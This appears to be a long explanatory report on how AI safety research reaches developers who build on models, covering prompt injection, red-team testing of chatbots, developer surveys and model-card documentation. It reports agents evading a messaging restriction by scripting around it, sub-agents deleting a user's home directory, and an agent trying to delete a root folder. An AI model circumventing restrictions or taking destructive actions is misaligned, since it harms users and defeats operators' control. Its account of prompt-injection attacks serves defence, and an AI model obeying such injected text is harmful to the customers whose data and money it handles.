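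In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Developers can prevent SQL injection by making the database treat the text purely as data. A language model has no equivalent safeguard, because it receives instructions and data as one series of tokens. David C thinks prompt injection may never be fully preventable.

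Public competitions give some idea of how well current defences work. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which 464 people made about 272,000 attack attempts against 13 models from 2025. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its reply gave no sign of it. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

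Real attackers would usually succeed less often per attempt than the contestants, who could see the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. But attackers can try again. If each email had an independent 0.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 200 emails would succeed is 63% (1 − 0.995^200).

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier competition that drew about 1.8 million attack attempts against 22 models. Attempts to extract confidential information succeeded 29.8% of the time when they came through outside content, such as a web page, and 7.8% of the time when the user made them directly. A shop that tests only what customers type into the chat window could miss the more serious weakness.

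Teaching models to tell instructions from data would help, but probably not enough. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that false data can cause harm even if the agent follows no outside instruction, such as when the data puts the wrong details into a tool call. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) argues that the problem is increasingly one of judgement. For example, "Please refund my order" is an instruction in a customer's email, but the shop's assistant should sometimes act on it and would be useless if it ignored every such request.

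The £50 refund limit still works when an email has fooled the model, so permissions matter more than the wording of the assistant's instructions. David C recommends fixed limits of this kind and quotes the rule that when a model processes text from somebody, its privileges should drop to that person's. However, strict limits also block some legitimate requests.

### Testing the whole application

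*Measuring What Matters* (Goh, Khoo and colleagues, 2025) sets out a procedure from Singapore's Government Technology Agency for testing finished chatbots. A model-level test usually measures how a model by itself handles a standard list of harmful requests. In the Singapore procedure, testers send prompts to the complete application, with its instructions, documents and guardrails in place, and examine only the output.

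The developers first decide what would count as a failure in their own product. The agency chose three categories:

- **Undesirable content:** hate, insults, sexual content, violence, self-harm and other misconduct.
- **Specialised advice:** legal, financial and medical questions, because people may put too much trust in a government chatbot.
- **Political content:** domestic politics, geopolitics and policies on race or religion, because the public service has to stay neutral.

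A model's maker is unlikely to consider a summary of a parliamentary debate unsafe, but a government department might. The categories of unsafe output also vary by product, so a chatbot that teaches biology can skip medical questions.

The developers then write prompts that resemble what local users would type, ranging from plain requests to jailbreaks, and send them automatically. A classifier or another model judges the answers, and people should check its accuracy. The safety score is the number of safe answers divided by the number of prompts.

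Goh and colleagues give the example of a refund chatbot that receives a message about self-harm. A general-purpose safety classifier would probably accept a kind and harmless reply, but that reply would be a failure if the company had decided that the chatbot shouldn't discuss self-harm at all.

The agency tried the procedure on two public-facing chatbots before launch, using 1,600 basic prompts and 33,600 harder ones made by inserting the basic prompts into attack templates. The chatbots responded quite differently, which Goh and colleagues attribute to differences in configuration and context. The researchers report that the tests revealed risks early enough for the developers to address them. They don't give the scores or describe the problems, so the pilot is better evidence that such testing is practical than that it makes applications much safer. They also warn that a perfect score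 doesn't mean zero risk, and that a poor one needn't prevent a launch if, for example, users have to log in.

The bicycle shop would need its own list of failures, such as revealing another customer's address or recommending the wrong brake pads. It would also have to test the assistant's actions, since the Singapore procedure concentrates on written answers. For these tests, the shop would need to connect the assistant to invented customer records, plant instructions in some test emails, and check every tool call and every reply. Checking only the calls could miss harmful replies. In Nawal and colleagues' experiment, Mistral-7B opened the page for 7.8% of harmful requests but gave harmful answers to 67.2%, mostly from its own knowledge.

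Such tests can be cheap to run, though writing good scenarios takes time. Cartagena and Teixeira spent about $120 on API fees for their whole experiment. A shop that bought a finished agent would depend partly on what the agent's maker disclosed about its testing.

### Before the assistant gets customer records and refunds

For the shop, these findings turn into some fairly ordinary software decisions. Before connecting the assistant to customer records and payments, its builders would need to know:

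- **Whose records it can open.** The software behind the lookup tool should return only the records of the customer who has logged in, whatever the model asks for. A sender's address on an email is not enough, because people can fake it.
- **How much money it could lose.** A £50 limit on each refund doesn't stop a hundred refunds of £49. The payment program also needs a daily limit, and it should check that the order exists and return money only to the original card.
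- **Which part reads strangers' text.** The model that reads incoming mail doesn't need the refund tool. It can fill in a form with an order number and a reason, which a separate program checks against the shop's records.
- **What staff see when they approve a refund.** They should see the order itself as well as the assistant's summary, because a successful attack may leave no trace in the summary.
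- **What the logs contain.** The shop needs a record of every tool call and its details. Repeated failed calls may be an early sign that somebody is trying out an attack.
- **When to test again.** A new tool, a new source of documents or a different version of the model can make the old results out of date.

The builders would also have to decide whether they can accept the remaining risk. David C advises that a system that can't tolerate that risk may not be a good use for a language model. The shop could let the assistant explain the returns policy and leave refunds to the staff.

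## What do downstream developers know, and what do they do?

Downstream developers say safety matters to them, and most can name several ways an AI product might fail. It is much less clear how many know about research like the fine-tuning experiments, because the main studies cover developers' worries and habits but do not test their knowledge.

Gao and colleagues, who named the knowledge transfer gap, did the most comprehensive of these studies. They interviewed developers, surveyed a larger group, and compared the developers' worries with reports of AI systems that had gone wrong.

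### Who took part

To find interviewees, the researchers listed 868 Hugging Face users who either paid for an account or belonged to a company or non-profit with more than 50 members on the site. They wrote to 667 of them. Seventeen booked an interview and 13 turned up, but two of those gave no useful answers. The researchers also interviewed five developers from their own professional networks, so they had 16 interviews to analyse.

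Each interview took about an hour and covered a project from choosing a model through development and testing to release and maintenance. At each stage, the interviewer asked what worried the developer, what they did about it and what made that difficult.

These 16 people were probably better informed than most downstream developers. Nine had PhDs, and seven worked for large organisations. Only one was an open-source developer, because two others gave unusable answers. About 98% of those invited never gave an interview, and those who did may have been unusually interested in the subject.

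The survey's 86 respondents were less experienced. They came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and had to work in IT and describe a recent AI project of their own. About half had built no more than five products with pre-trained models, and 47% had only one or two years' experience of deep learning, the kind of machine learning behind these models. The researchers based the survey's 43 questions on the interviews.

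### High concern, uneven practice

The interviewees were concerned about data (such as privacy leaks), the model's behaviour (such as false or biased answers), and misuse or exploitation by other people. Survey respondents rated these concerns between 4.2 and 4.6 on average, on a scale where 5 meant "extremely important". Spisak, Greco and colleagues found a similar result, about 8 out of 10, when they surveyed members of the AI Alliance, a group of companies, universities and non-profits, around 2024.

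Ratings like these are weak evidence of what developers know. Few people would tell a researcher that safety is unimportant, and a developer can be very worried about data leaks without knowing how they happen.

Gao and colleagues also asked respondents to rate various precautions from 1 ("I don't do this at all") to 4 ("I prioritise this as a critical task"). Cleaning and filtering the data had the highest average, 3.25, followed by security measures, such as keeping data on the company's own computers, at 3.24. Collecting users' feedback about failures had the lowest, 2.86, and about 13% of respondents never did it. Documentation also scored fairly low, with 24% to 34% of respondents giving it low priority, depending on the type of concern.

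Respondents tested for problems with the model's behaviour more often (3.22) than for data problems (2.95) or misuse (2.94). But "testing" covers a wide range of effort. One interviewee, who had a PhD and worked for a large organisation, described picking some questions at random and checking whether the answers were safe. Another described scoring a whole set of examples automatically and passing the worst to human reviewers. Both could honestly say in a survey that they test their models, and so could the bicycle shop's programmer, who read sixty answers.

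The first stage seems to be the weakest. Practices such as assessing risks before development came up in only three to five of the 16 interviews. Some interviewees trusted the supplier instead. One said that many people choose Meta's models and that "you don't really need to think too much about the ethical side". A good reputation is a reasonable starting point, but it applies to the original model, which the developer is about to change or connect to something else.

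The survey can't confirm that developers neglect this stage. To keep it short, the researchers asked only about practices that at least half of the interviewees had mentioned. Leaving out the rarer practices makes developers look more careful than a complete list would, and it means the finding about the first stage depends on 16 interviewees. Even if they were a random sample, a count of five would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 11% to 59%. An interviewee could also follow a practice for years and not think to mention it in an hour's conversation.

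### Does this show a knowledge transfer gap?

Gao and colleagues argue that knowledge about preventing AI failures is not reaching downstream developers. They point out that researchers have proposed many ways to prevent failures and regulators have written rules, yet failures are still common, and 86% of the survey's respondents agreed that gaps in technical knowledge are a challenge.

They may be right, but the 86% is weaker evidence than it looks, because respondents agreed with nearly everything:

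| Proposed challenge | Respondents who agreed |
|---|---|
| Models are hard to interpret | 87% |
| Gaps in technical knowledge | 86% |
| Lack of benchmarks and measures | 85% |
| Lack of monitoring systems | 85% |
| Unreliable methods | 84% |
| Too few staff | 83% |
| Models are hard to monitor and maintain | 83% |
| Unclear policies | 79% |
| Too little money and time | 74% |
| Preventing failures makes performance worse | 64% |

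With 86 respondents, chance could move a figure of 86% by about 7 points either way, so the order of the top seven items means very little. Staffing and poor documentation tied for the highest average agreement, at 4.26 out of 5, slightly ahead of knowledge. Respondents could agree with every item without having to choose between them. Asking which problem had most recently stopped them from doing a safety test would have been more informative.

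It is also unclear whose knowledge the respondents had in mind. The researchers describe this challenge as unfamiliarity with the terms and techniques for preventing failures. But the interviewee they quote was talking about users, most of whom do not know what a "privacy budget" is (a limit on how much a dataset can reveal about any one person). The researchers also mention teams that use the same terms differently. A respondent who agreed that knowledge gaps are a challenge could therefore have been thinking of customers or colleagues.

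#### What the incidents can show

The researchers sorted 874 cases by the concerns raised in the interviews. The cases came from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm and near-harm from AI systems. Unreliable models played a part in 50.3% of the cases, and irresponsible use, unintended use or over-reliance played a part in 30.9%. Some cases (15.1%) involved both kinds of failure, so about two-thirds (50.3 + 30.9 − 15.1 = 66.1%) involved at least one.

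These incidents involved other people's systems, and a higher proportion of those were safety-critical than in the interviews, where only two of the 16 developers worked on such systems. The database also doesn't record systems that worked, so it can't be used to calculate a failure rate.

The larger difficulty is that incident reports rarely show what the developer knew. To blame a failure on poor knowledge transfer, we would need to know that a relevant finding existed at the time, that the developer had not received it or had not seen its relevance, and that using it would probably have prevented the harm. Gao and colleagues give the example of employers who laid people off solely because of an AI system's decision. They think the employers could have avoided or reduced the harm by following the human oversight requirements in ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. They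 may be right, but the employers may have read the standard and ignored it, and the people who built the software may have warned against using it that way.

#### The researchers' own caveats

Gao and colleagues acknowledge many of these limits, including that the developers described their own practices and nobody watched them work. They relied on what survey respondents said about their jobs, although they removed 15 people whose project descriptions were unconvincing and two who failed attention checks. They contacted the largest organisations first, and more of their interviewees worked on language than on images. They do not claim that the results apply to safety-critical systems, which usually have stricter rules, and they do not link the incidents directly to their interviewees.

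The researchers asked about worries before practices, hoping that answers about practices would stay close to real experience. This order could also have had the opposite effect, because someone who has just called data leaks a serious concern may not want to admit that they do nothing about them.

No new themes appeared after the thirteenth interview. This suggests that the list of themes is fairly complete for developers of this kind, but it does not make the counts more precise.

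However, Gao and colleagues cite earlier research in which many people who reuse models read machine-learning papers to help them make decisions. Some findings evidently do reach developers directly, at least those who are comfortable with academic papers.

### The missing worry about harmless data

The most interesting evidence of a gap may be that the themes Gao and colleagues published from their interviews do not include Qi and colleagues' 2023 finding that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. In those themes, interviewees worry about bad content in the fine-tuning data, such as private information or toxic text. They also describe fine-tuning as a way to make a model safer, sometimes with a loss of accuracy.

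A developer who thinks about fine-tuning this way would clean the data carefully and then assume the model was as safe as before. That is consistent with the survey, where cleaning and filtering data was the most common precaution. Cleaning is a sensible defence against leaks and offensive text, but the bicycle shop could remove every customer's name and every rude sentence from its old emails and still not know whether training on the rest had weakened the assistant's refusals.

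This is only suggestive. The interviewers don't appear to have asked about the effect, and a developer may know about it without mentioning it. Three of the 16 interviewees worked only with images, where many models have no refusals to lose. The researchers also sorted the interviewees' concerns into 29 codes and then into broader themes, so a passing remark might have been lost. They list their interview protocol, coding process and survey responses as public, but privacy rules prevent them from sharing the transcripts, so outsiders can't search the interviews for remarks about harmless data.

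Fraser and colleagues write that most well-intentioned developers are "likely unaware" that they are releasing a model with reduced safety. This is plausible, but it is an informed guess, because they tested models and did not ask any developers.

*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) reports that benign fine-tuning can make a model look less safe or safer than the original, depending on the benchmark and how the answers are judged. A developer who says "our model was fine after fine-tuning" might therefore be right by one reasonable test. Someone who believes that fine-tuning always ruins safety has misunderstood the research.

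#### What developers report as bugs

Bug reports also show what developers notice, and unlike interview answers, they aren't shaped by a wish to please an interviewer. In *From Release to Adoption*, Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues (2025) studied issue reports, which are public notes where a program's developers and users describe bugs and request changes. They read 8,373 reports from 31 active open-source Python projects that use popular models, selected from a dataset of 28,575 GitHub projects that reuse pre-trained models. Of those reports, 840, or about 10%, concerned a reused model.

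The study sorted the problems into seven categories: using the model, its performance, the software environment, documentation, hardware limits, resource configuration, and requests for new functions. No category is named for safety. In a typical example, from a project that extracts information from text, images and sound, a developer wanted to replace the language model BERT with a lighter tool because BERT was slowing everything down. Issues about reused models took significantly longer to resolve than other issues.

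These reports don't show that the developers did not care about safety. The dataset dates from July 2023, three months before Qi and colleagues published their finding, so nobody could have expected reports about it. Some complaints about harmful answers may have been counted under a broader category. One project also supplied 239 of the 840 reports.

A more basic reason issue reports would miss weakened refusals is that people report problems they can see, such as a crash, a slow reply or a wrong answer, and weakened refusals aren't visible until somebody makes a harmful request. The study is better evidence of what competes for developers' attention, much of which is getting the model to run at all.

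### Knowing about a risk and acting on it

Developers can also know about a risk and not address it. Lee, He and colleagues (2026) studied this more directly in *The Perils of Agency* by interviewing 35 IBM developers, each from a different product team, who were building AI agents for customers or staff.

They organised the interviews around three conditions for taking a precaution: awareness (knowing about the risk), motivation (wanting to deal with it) and ability (having the means to do so). The framework comes from research on why ordinary computer users do or don't follow security advice. It fits the knowledge transfer gap well because developers become aware of a risk when a finding reaches them and they can see its relevance, while motivation and ability affect whether they then act on it.

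Before the interview, the developers chose the principles, such as privacy or reliability, that most concerned them for their own product, and rated the relevance of each risk on a list. During the interview, each developer ranked five relevant risks that the researchers had picked at random, and explained the ranking. Each then drew a diagram of one risk their team had tried to reduce, showing its causes and consequences and the precautions against them.

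These are some of the main counts:

| | What developers described | Number out of 35 |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | Inaccurate results, made worse as errors build up over several steps | 19 |
| | Actions that people cannot explain or trace | 16 |
| | Leaks of confidential or personal information | 14 |
| | Attacks on connected systems, or damage to them | 10 |
| | Agents that break their own rules | 8 |
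| Motivation | Giving priority to risks that affect how well the agent does its task | 14 |
| | Giving priority to risks that could put users off | 13 |
| | Giving priority to failures after release | 12 |
| | Giving priority to risks of breaking regulations | 11 |
| | Precautions that add to engineering costs | 22 |
| | Risks that seem to belong partly to another team | 15 |
| Ability | Checking the agent's actions or output | 14 |
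| | Filtering what goes into and out of the agent | 11 |
| | Limiting access to data and tools | 9 |
| | Asking a person to approve or change the agent's plan | 7 |
| | Precautions that work inconsistently | 17 |
| | A lack of mature precautions | 13 |

These counts cover only what came up in conversation, so they don't measure how common each precaution is. Seven developers described human approval, but the other 28 may also restrict what their agents do, because each developer drew a diagram for only one risk.

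Many of the developers held views that research on agents supports. One of the eight who worried about the agent breaking rules said its constraints were "not really constraints", which agrees with experiments in which prompt warnings had only a limited effect. Several realised that a precaution that uses a language model can fail in the same unpredictable way as the agent.

Some of this knowledge came from experience. One developer found in testing that an attacker could take over the computer running the agent. IBM's cybersecurity team also noticed the same developer's agent trying to find and delete the root folder, which contains everything else on a computer. Developers can learn about a danger this way without reading any research, but only if somebody happens to see the failure.

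#### Ranking risks by their effect on the business

The developers mostly ranked risks by their likely effect on the product and business. For example, one prioritized the exposure of personal data to outside tools because clients always asked about it. Another, whose agent answered questions about credit cards, could not accept invented answers because mistakes about regulations could cost users heavily. A third put off dealing with the risk that the agent might exploit users' trust because it belonged much later in the product's plans.

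Business interests and safety often coincide, as in the credit card example. The ranking becomes a problem when a risk has no obvious effect on sales or performance. The developers said little about job losses or the wider effects of agents on users' privacy, although 14 mentioned leaks of confidential or personal information. Lee and colleagues are careful not to conclude that the developers were unaware of these issues.

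Some developers also ranked a risk low because they thought they had already dealt with it or could easily do so, not because they had ignored it. One was not very worried about mistakes in tool calls because the team's agents "don't hallucinate anymore", especially with larger models. Finding out whether that judgement is well founded or dangerous would require testing the agents, not just interviewing the developer.

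A false refund costs the bicycle shop money immediately, but a weakened refusal does no harm until a customer encounters it. A programmer who ranked risks as the IBM developers did would probably fix the refund tool first and might never get to the refusal test, even after reading all the research on fine-tuning.

These interviews probably overstate what developers in general know. Everyone in the study worked for one large company, which had an AI ethics board and its own governance software. The researchers also recruited people who had already worked on the risks of agents. If even this group found it hard to justify or choose precautions, developers at smaller firms probably do too, but the study can't show how much harder it is for them.

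#### Builders of coding agents

A newer study, *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (Lyu, Williams and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the same thing happens among some of the most expert developers. It draws on interviews with 20 people who build agents for software engineering, such as coding assistants, and a survey of 80 more. Fifteen of the interviewees worked for big technology companies.

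Some teams knew about the risks but were reluctant to add safeguards that might make the agent perform worse. One interviewee said, "Everyone knows it is dangerous," but the team put efficiency first and dealt with problems when they occurred. Another described an agent that spent nearly an hour writing scripts until it found a way around a restriction on sending out messages. In another case, an agent started several thousand sub-agents, which lost track of their instructions and deleted a user's home directory.

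The paper supports this point mainly with quotations, so it is hard to tell how common the attitude is. But these people plainly had more than a vague idea of the danger, and another warning would probably have changed little.

In the survey, 80.8% of respondents rated it effective to enforce the most important limits outside the prompt, for example through restricted permissions and human approval. Security specialists recommend much the same approach to defend against prompt injection.

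However, respondents liked most of the practices on the list, and several others scored between 68% and 84%. Recognising a good idea on a questionnaire is also much easier than thinking of it while building a product, and the question did not cover whether respondents had followed the practice themselves. Most respondents (55 of 80) came from Prolific, although their ratings did not differ significantly from those of people the researchers recruited through LinkedIn and personal contacts.

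### Some of the missing knowledge does not exist yet

Developers complain about testing in all four studies that asked about their difficulties. One of Gao and colleagues' interviewees said there was no measure for deciding whether a model is safe enough, and 85% of their survey respondents agreed that benchmarks and measures are lacking. Better safety tests were the top request in the AI Alliance survey, and Spisak and colleagues report that people still do not trust the current ones. At IBM, 10 of the 35 developers found it hard to assess the risks of their agents. Lyu and colleagues found that 18 of 20 builders of coding agents had no reliable way to tell whether an agent's output was really good, although their questions covered software quality in general, of which safety is only one part.

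Some of these developers may not have come across a test that would help them. Researchers have published many, and the AI Alliance post lists more than a dozen free tools and benchmarks. But developers often need a test for their own product, and one may not exist. One IBM developer, who was building an agent for legal and compliance work, said there was almost no way to tell whether an answer was correct. Another had such a specialised product that the team needed its own examples, which were difficult to get from the client.

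The developers' distrust also has some basis in research. Fraser and colleagues showed how much a fine-tuned model's safety score can change between runs. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* adds that fine-tuning a model to give yes-or-no or multiple-choice answers can damage its ability to write coherent replies. A standard safety benchmark may then not work properly, and a developer who ran one might get a reassuring score from a model that was mostly producing nonsense.

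This affects the size of the knowledge transfer gap, which covers only what research has established. If nobody has a sound way to test a certain kind of agent, there is no finding to communicate to its developer. The 85% who want better benchmarks probably include both people who need a better guide to existing tests and people who need a test that nobody has written, but the survey doesn't distinguish between them.

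### Where developers get their safety knowledge

Respondents to the AI Alliance survey said they learned about AI safety mainly from teams inside their own organisation and from NIST, the US government's standards agency. Some also used specialist safety companies and cloud providers. Other sources they mentioned included research and DEF CON, a large hacker conference. Spisak and colleagues received 110 responses, about half from established companies.

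If this is typical, many developers learn about research second-hand. An internal team may well read the papers and pass on the important parts, but what developers hear then depends on what the team noticed and thought worth repeating. The survey didn't track any particular finding from paper to developer, so it can't show how much gets lost.

The respondents are also an unusual group, because their organisations had joined an alliance that runs a working group on trust and safety. They said legal requirements were their strongest reason to care about safety, followed by regulation and customer satisfaction. Most had the EU's AI Act in mind, wherever they were based. Two-thirds had not seen any use of AI that seemed too risky to deploy. That might reflect sensible product choices, or they might have missed some risks.

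An internal team doesn't guarantee that knowledge reaches the people who build the product. Nine of the 35 IBM developers told Lee and colleagues that agents were too new for the company to have established practices or expertise, so they had to rely on their own judgement. One said they had "zero resources available". Yet IBM has a public catalogue of AI risks, the AI Risk Atlas, which the researchers used to prepare the interviews and sort the answers.

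This may be the clearest sign of a transfer gap in any of these studies, because the developer's own company had the information. It isn't conclusive, since the developer may have known about the catalogue and wanted something more practical, such as working code or an experienced colleague. The catalogue also did not fully cover three of the ten risks the developers raised, including agents that break their own rules.

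The bicycle shop has no internal safety team, so it depends much more on what the upstream developer chose to write down. In the survey by Gao and colleagues, poor documentation tied for first among the challenges.

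## What do model makers tell the people who build on their models?

Model makers usually explain how to run a model and how well it performs. They are much less likely to explain how it fails, and a developer who wants to know how fine-tuning might affect the model's refusals will probably find nothing. A few makers of closed models publish long accounts of failures, but these cover the model as the company tested it, not the products customers build with it.

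### What a model card was designed to carry

In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed that every released model come with a model card, a record of one or two pages similar to the datasheets that come with electronic components. The card would have nine sections, including the model's intended use, test data, results, and caveats. They expected its readers to include software developers who build products on the model and people deciding whether to fine-tune it.

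"Model Cards for Model Reporting" includes two example cards, one for a program that detects smiles in photographs and one for a program that detects toxic comments. The main worry at the time was that such models worked worse for some groups of people, so the card format includes separate results by characteristics such as age, sex and skin type. It has no section on refusals or jailbreaks because it predates chatbots with safety training.

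A developer who plans to fine-tune a chat model or connect it to tools needs to know which safety tests the maker ran, on which version, how the model failed, and how modified versions behaved. The 2018 model card design covers much of this, but it has no section on what happens after fine-tuning. It includes test results and a version number, partly so that readers can match known bugs to the right version. It also includes out-of-scope uses, an idea that Mitchell and colleagues took from warning labels on food and toys.

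A useful entry could be as short as this one, which uses invented figures: "Version 2.1 complied with 9 of 500 harmful requests, mostly about fraud. After we fine-tuned it on 1,600 everyday instructions, it complied with 140. Test your own version." The bicycle shop's programmer could read that in a few seconds and would know to test the shop's version.

### How common is safety information?

Four studies have counted safety information on Hugging Face. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined 32,111 model cards from October 2022, and *RiskRAG* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) examined 450,000 from July 2024. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) graded a varied set of 100 cards. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most downloaded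 open-weight models on 11 January 2026, of which 99.6% had a card.

| Study | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | A section on limitations | 17.4% |
| Rao and colleagues | Text about risks | 14% |
| Mamirov and colleagues | Any mention of safety evaluation | about 65% |
| Chae and colleagues | Safety-related keywords | 75.2% |

Part of the difference comes from the samples, since the two large studies included the cards of obscure hobby projects, while Chae and colleagues looked only at popular models. Even in 2022, 39% of the 100 most downloaded models with cards had a section on limitations. Time probably explains less of the difference, because Rao and colleagues counted almost two years after Liang and colleagues and got a slightly lower figure.

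The studies also applied different standards. Liang and colleagues looked for a whole section, whereas Chae and colleagues looked for words from a list based on a US government guide to AI risks. Some of those words are common in any model card. "Capabilities" counts toward chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, the second most common category with 256 models, so a card that advertises a model's coding capabilities would qualify. "Environment" counts toward environmental harm, though it could easily refer to a software environment. The list doesn't include "refusal" or "jailbreak", so the search could also miss the information that a fine-tuner most wants.

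The 75.2% figure is therefore probably too high an estimate of how many popular models come with real safety information, and it doesn't measure how many come with test results. Chae and colleagues complain about disclaimers such as "may generate harmful content", which makers often print without describing the test, the failures or the conditions that made the failures worse. Mamirov and colleagues graded each topic as detailed, only mentioned or absent, and found that cards often mentioned safety evaluation but rarely described it in depth. More than 90% of the same cards covered the model's architecture, performance scores and computing needs.

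In 2022, 89% of the limitations sections in the model cards of the 100 most downloaded models contained a disclaimer, such as a note that the model was "not intended for production". Such a note may protect the maker, but a developer can't use it to decide what to test.

#### Popular models are not better documented

Across their 500 models, Chae and colleagues found no useful link between popularity and the depth of documentation. They measured depth by counting the keywords on each card, and downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in that count (R² < 0.01). The count varied more by maker, as Meta's and Google's cards tended to contain many of the keywords and Qwen's contained few.

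This doesn't necessarily contradict the 2022 finding that the top 100 models had limitations sections more often than the rest, because Chae and colleagues sampled only popular models and so couldn't compare them with obscure ones. A keyword count is also a crude measure of depth, since long cards tend to score well whatever they contain. Still, developers can't assume that one of the most downloaded models will have a thorough card.

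When the information does exist, it can be hard to find. Mamirov and colleagues counted 947 different section names on their 100 cards, including 97 for information about how to use the model. A developer comparing models can't look under the same heading on each card, and neither can software that reads the cards.

### Acceptable use policies

An acceptable use policy lists what a model's maker forbids people to do with the model. Chae and colleagues found one for 21.2% of the 500 models. The main policies, including those for Llama 4, Gemma and DeepSeek, all prohibit illegal uses, deception and harm to others. Some go further. DeepSeek's, for example, also restricts military use.

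The 21.2% excludes Qwen models, which made up 19.2% of the sample. Alibaba has a usage policy for Qwen on its website, but the model cards and licences don't refer to it. Including Qwen would raise the share to about 40%, but Chae and colleagues had a good reason to exclude it, because a developer could read a Qwen model's card and licence in full without learning that the policy exists.

A policy can also conflict with the licence, which gives people legal permission to use the model. Most Qwen models are released under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that allows almost any use. Chae and colleagues argue that this broad permission is incompatible with a separate list of prohibitions. Meta makes its policy part of the Llama licence, which gives the policy a stronger legal basis.

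The shop mainly needs to know how easily a customer could get its assistant to help with fraud. Even a clear policy wouldn't include that information, because it only lists forbidden uses, and the shop doesn't intend to use the assistant for fraud itself.

### Derivative models

Developers who start from a derivative depend on what its maker wrote about it, and few makers write about safety. Han and Takahashi collected the model cards of derivatives before choosing which models to audit. For Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, they found 562 derivatives and kept the 388 whose cards contained words related to fine-tuning or safety, such as "LoRA", "alignment" or "refusal".

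They then had a language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, read each card and answer four yes-or-no questions about what it documented:

| Topic | Cards with a "yes", out of 388 |
|---|---|
| The task the model was fine-tuned for | 331 |
| The fine-tuning method | 279 |
| The training data | 112 |
| Any safety-related intention or measure | 41 |

About 11% of the filtered cards documented anything about safety, or 7% of all 562 derivatives if none of the discarded cards did. Results for larger models were similar. Of 2,322 filtered cards for derivatives of Llama-3.1-8B, 324 (14%) got a "yes" on safety.

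These figures are generous, because a "yes" didn't require a safety test. A card could earn one by mentioning that the maker had deliberately removed the model's refusals. The judge was also a fairly small model and may have misread some cards. A safety note was a poor guide to the audit's safety scores. Aegis-SFT-DPO had one but was much less safe than the original, while Vikhr-Instruct had none and was safer.

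Han and Takahashi list no safety note for Alibaba's own Qwen3-1.7B card either, so the makers of its derivatives had little to pass on. When an original card does discuss risks, many people copy the text. Rao and colleagues found that 96% of the cards with risk information had exactly the same wording as one of an initial set of 2,672. Only about one in 170 of the 450,000 cards therefore has distinct risk text.

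Copying a parent model's card is sometimes reasonable. A quantised copy behaves much like its parent, so most of the parent's warnings probably still apply. After fine-tuning, however, the copied text describes the parent rather than the model the developer is using. Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026), in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, note that derivatives' cards often extend the original's. This is sensible as long as readers can tell the old text from the new, which isn't always easy. For example, one third-party upload on Hugging Face repeats the official Qwen3-1.7B description, down to the number of layers, but lacks metadata linking it to its parent.

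### Agents sold as finished products

Many businesses will buy an agent instead of building one. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) searched public sources for information about 30 prominent agents as they stood at the end of 2025. They looked for documents about the agent itself, not just the model inside it.

Only four of the 30 agents had their own safety document: OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. For 25 agents, Staufer and colleagues found no results from the company's internal safety tests, and for 23 they found nothing about testing by outsiders. Companies had published capability scores for nine agents, for example on how well they operate a computer, but often hadn't disclosed any safety evaluation.

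The index has eight fields for safety and evaluation, and 135 of the 240 entries in those fields were empty. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight. Agents for businesses, which the bicycle shop would probably be looking at, had the most gaps, with 66% of their entries empty, compared with 44% for chat assistants.

HubSpot's Breeze, for example, lets a company create agents by filling in templates. HubSpot lists security certifications and reports that PacketLabs tested its defences, but it doesn't give the method or the results. The customer decides which of the agent's actions need approval and is responsible for guardrails suited to its own agent. Staufer and colleagues call the finished agent a joint product that neither side can fully see. HubSpot doesn't know every setting in which customers will use it, and customers can't inspect the model.

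The index covers only public information, so a company with an empty entry may still have run tests. Staufer and colleagues invited the companies to correct the entries and got substantive comments on only four agents. A large customer might be able to see private test results before signing a contract, but a ten-person firm would have less bargaining power.

### An open model and a closed one

A fine-tuner can learn quite different things about Qwen3-1.7B and Anthropic's Claude. The Qwen card gives the model's size, number of layers and maximum text length. It includes starter code and suggests a setting to change if the model repeats itself endlessly. It directs readers to a blog and other documentation for test scores. The card for the base version, which Qwen released without chat training, is 2.94 kilobytes, about a page of text.

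The shop's programmer could work out from this whether the model will run on the shop's computer and how to start it, but not how often it refuses harmful requests or whether it still refuses them after fine-tuning. But the programmer can download the weights and run the same safety test before and after training the model on the shop's emails, which would be better evidence than any card could provide.

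The card for a much larger open model can have a similar emphasis. The Hugging Face card for *Kimi K3*, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, opens with the model's architecture and features. It links to a full report for developers who want more information.

Anthropic publishes system cards, which are long reports on a model and its safeguards. The June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 is 319 pages long, according to Bike4Mind's archive page *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*. At two minutes a page, it would take more than ten hours to read. Mamirov and colleagues compared documents from five leading companies and found that Anthropic's, which covered Claude 4.5 at the time, had the most detailed reporting on the system as a whole, including the risks of agents.

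Anthropic is also careful about versions. Two days after publishing its June *System Card* (2026), it added a list of corrections, including fixes to charts that carried the wrong model's name. Its September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 explains that these are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable has extra protections that block some tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Developers need to know which one a result refers to, and Anthropic's announcement page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, says that its scores are for Fable with the safeguards on unless otherwise noted.

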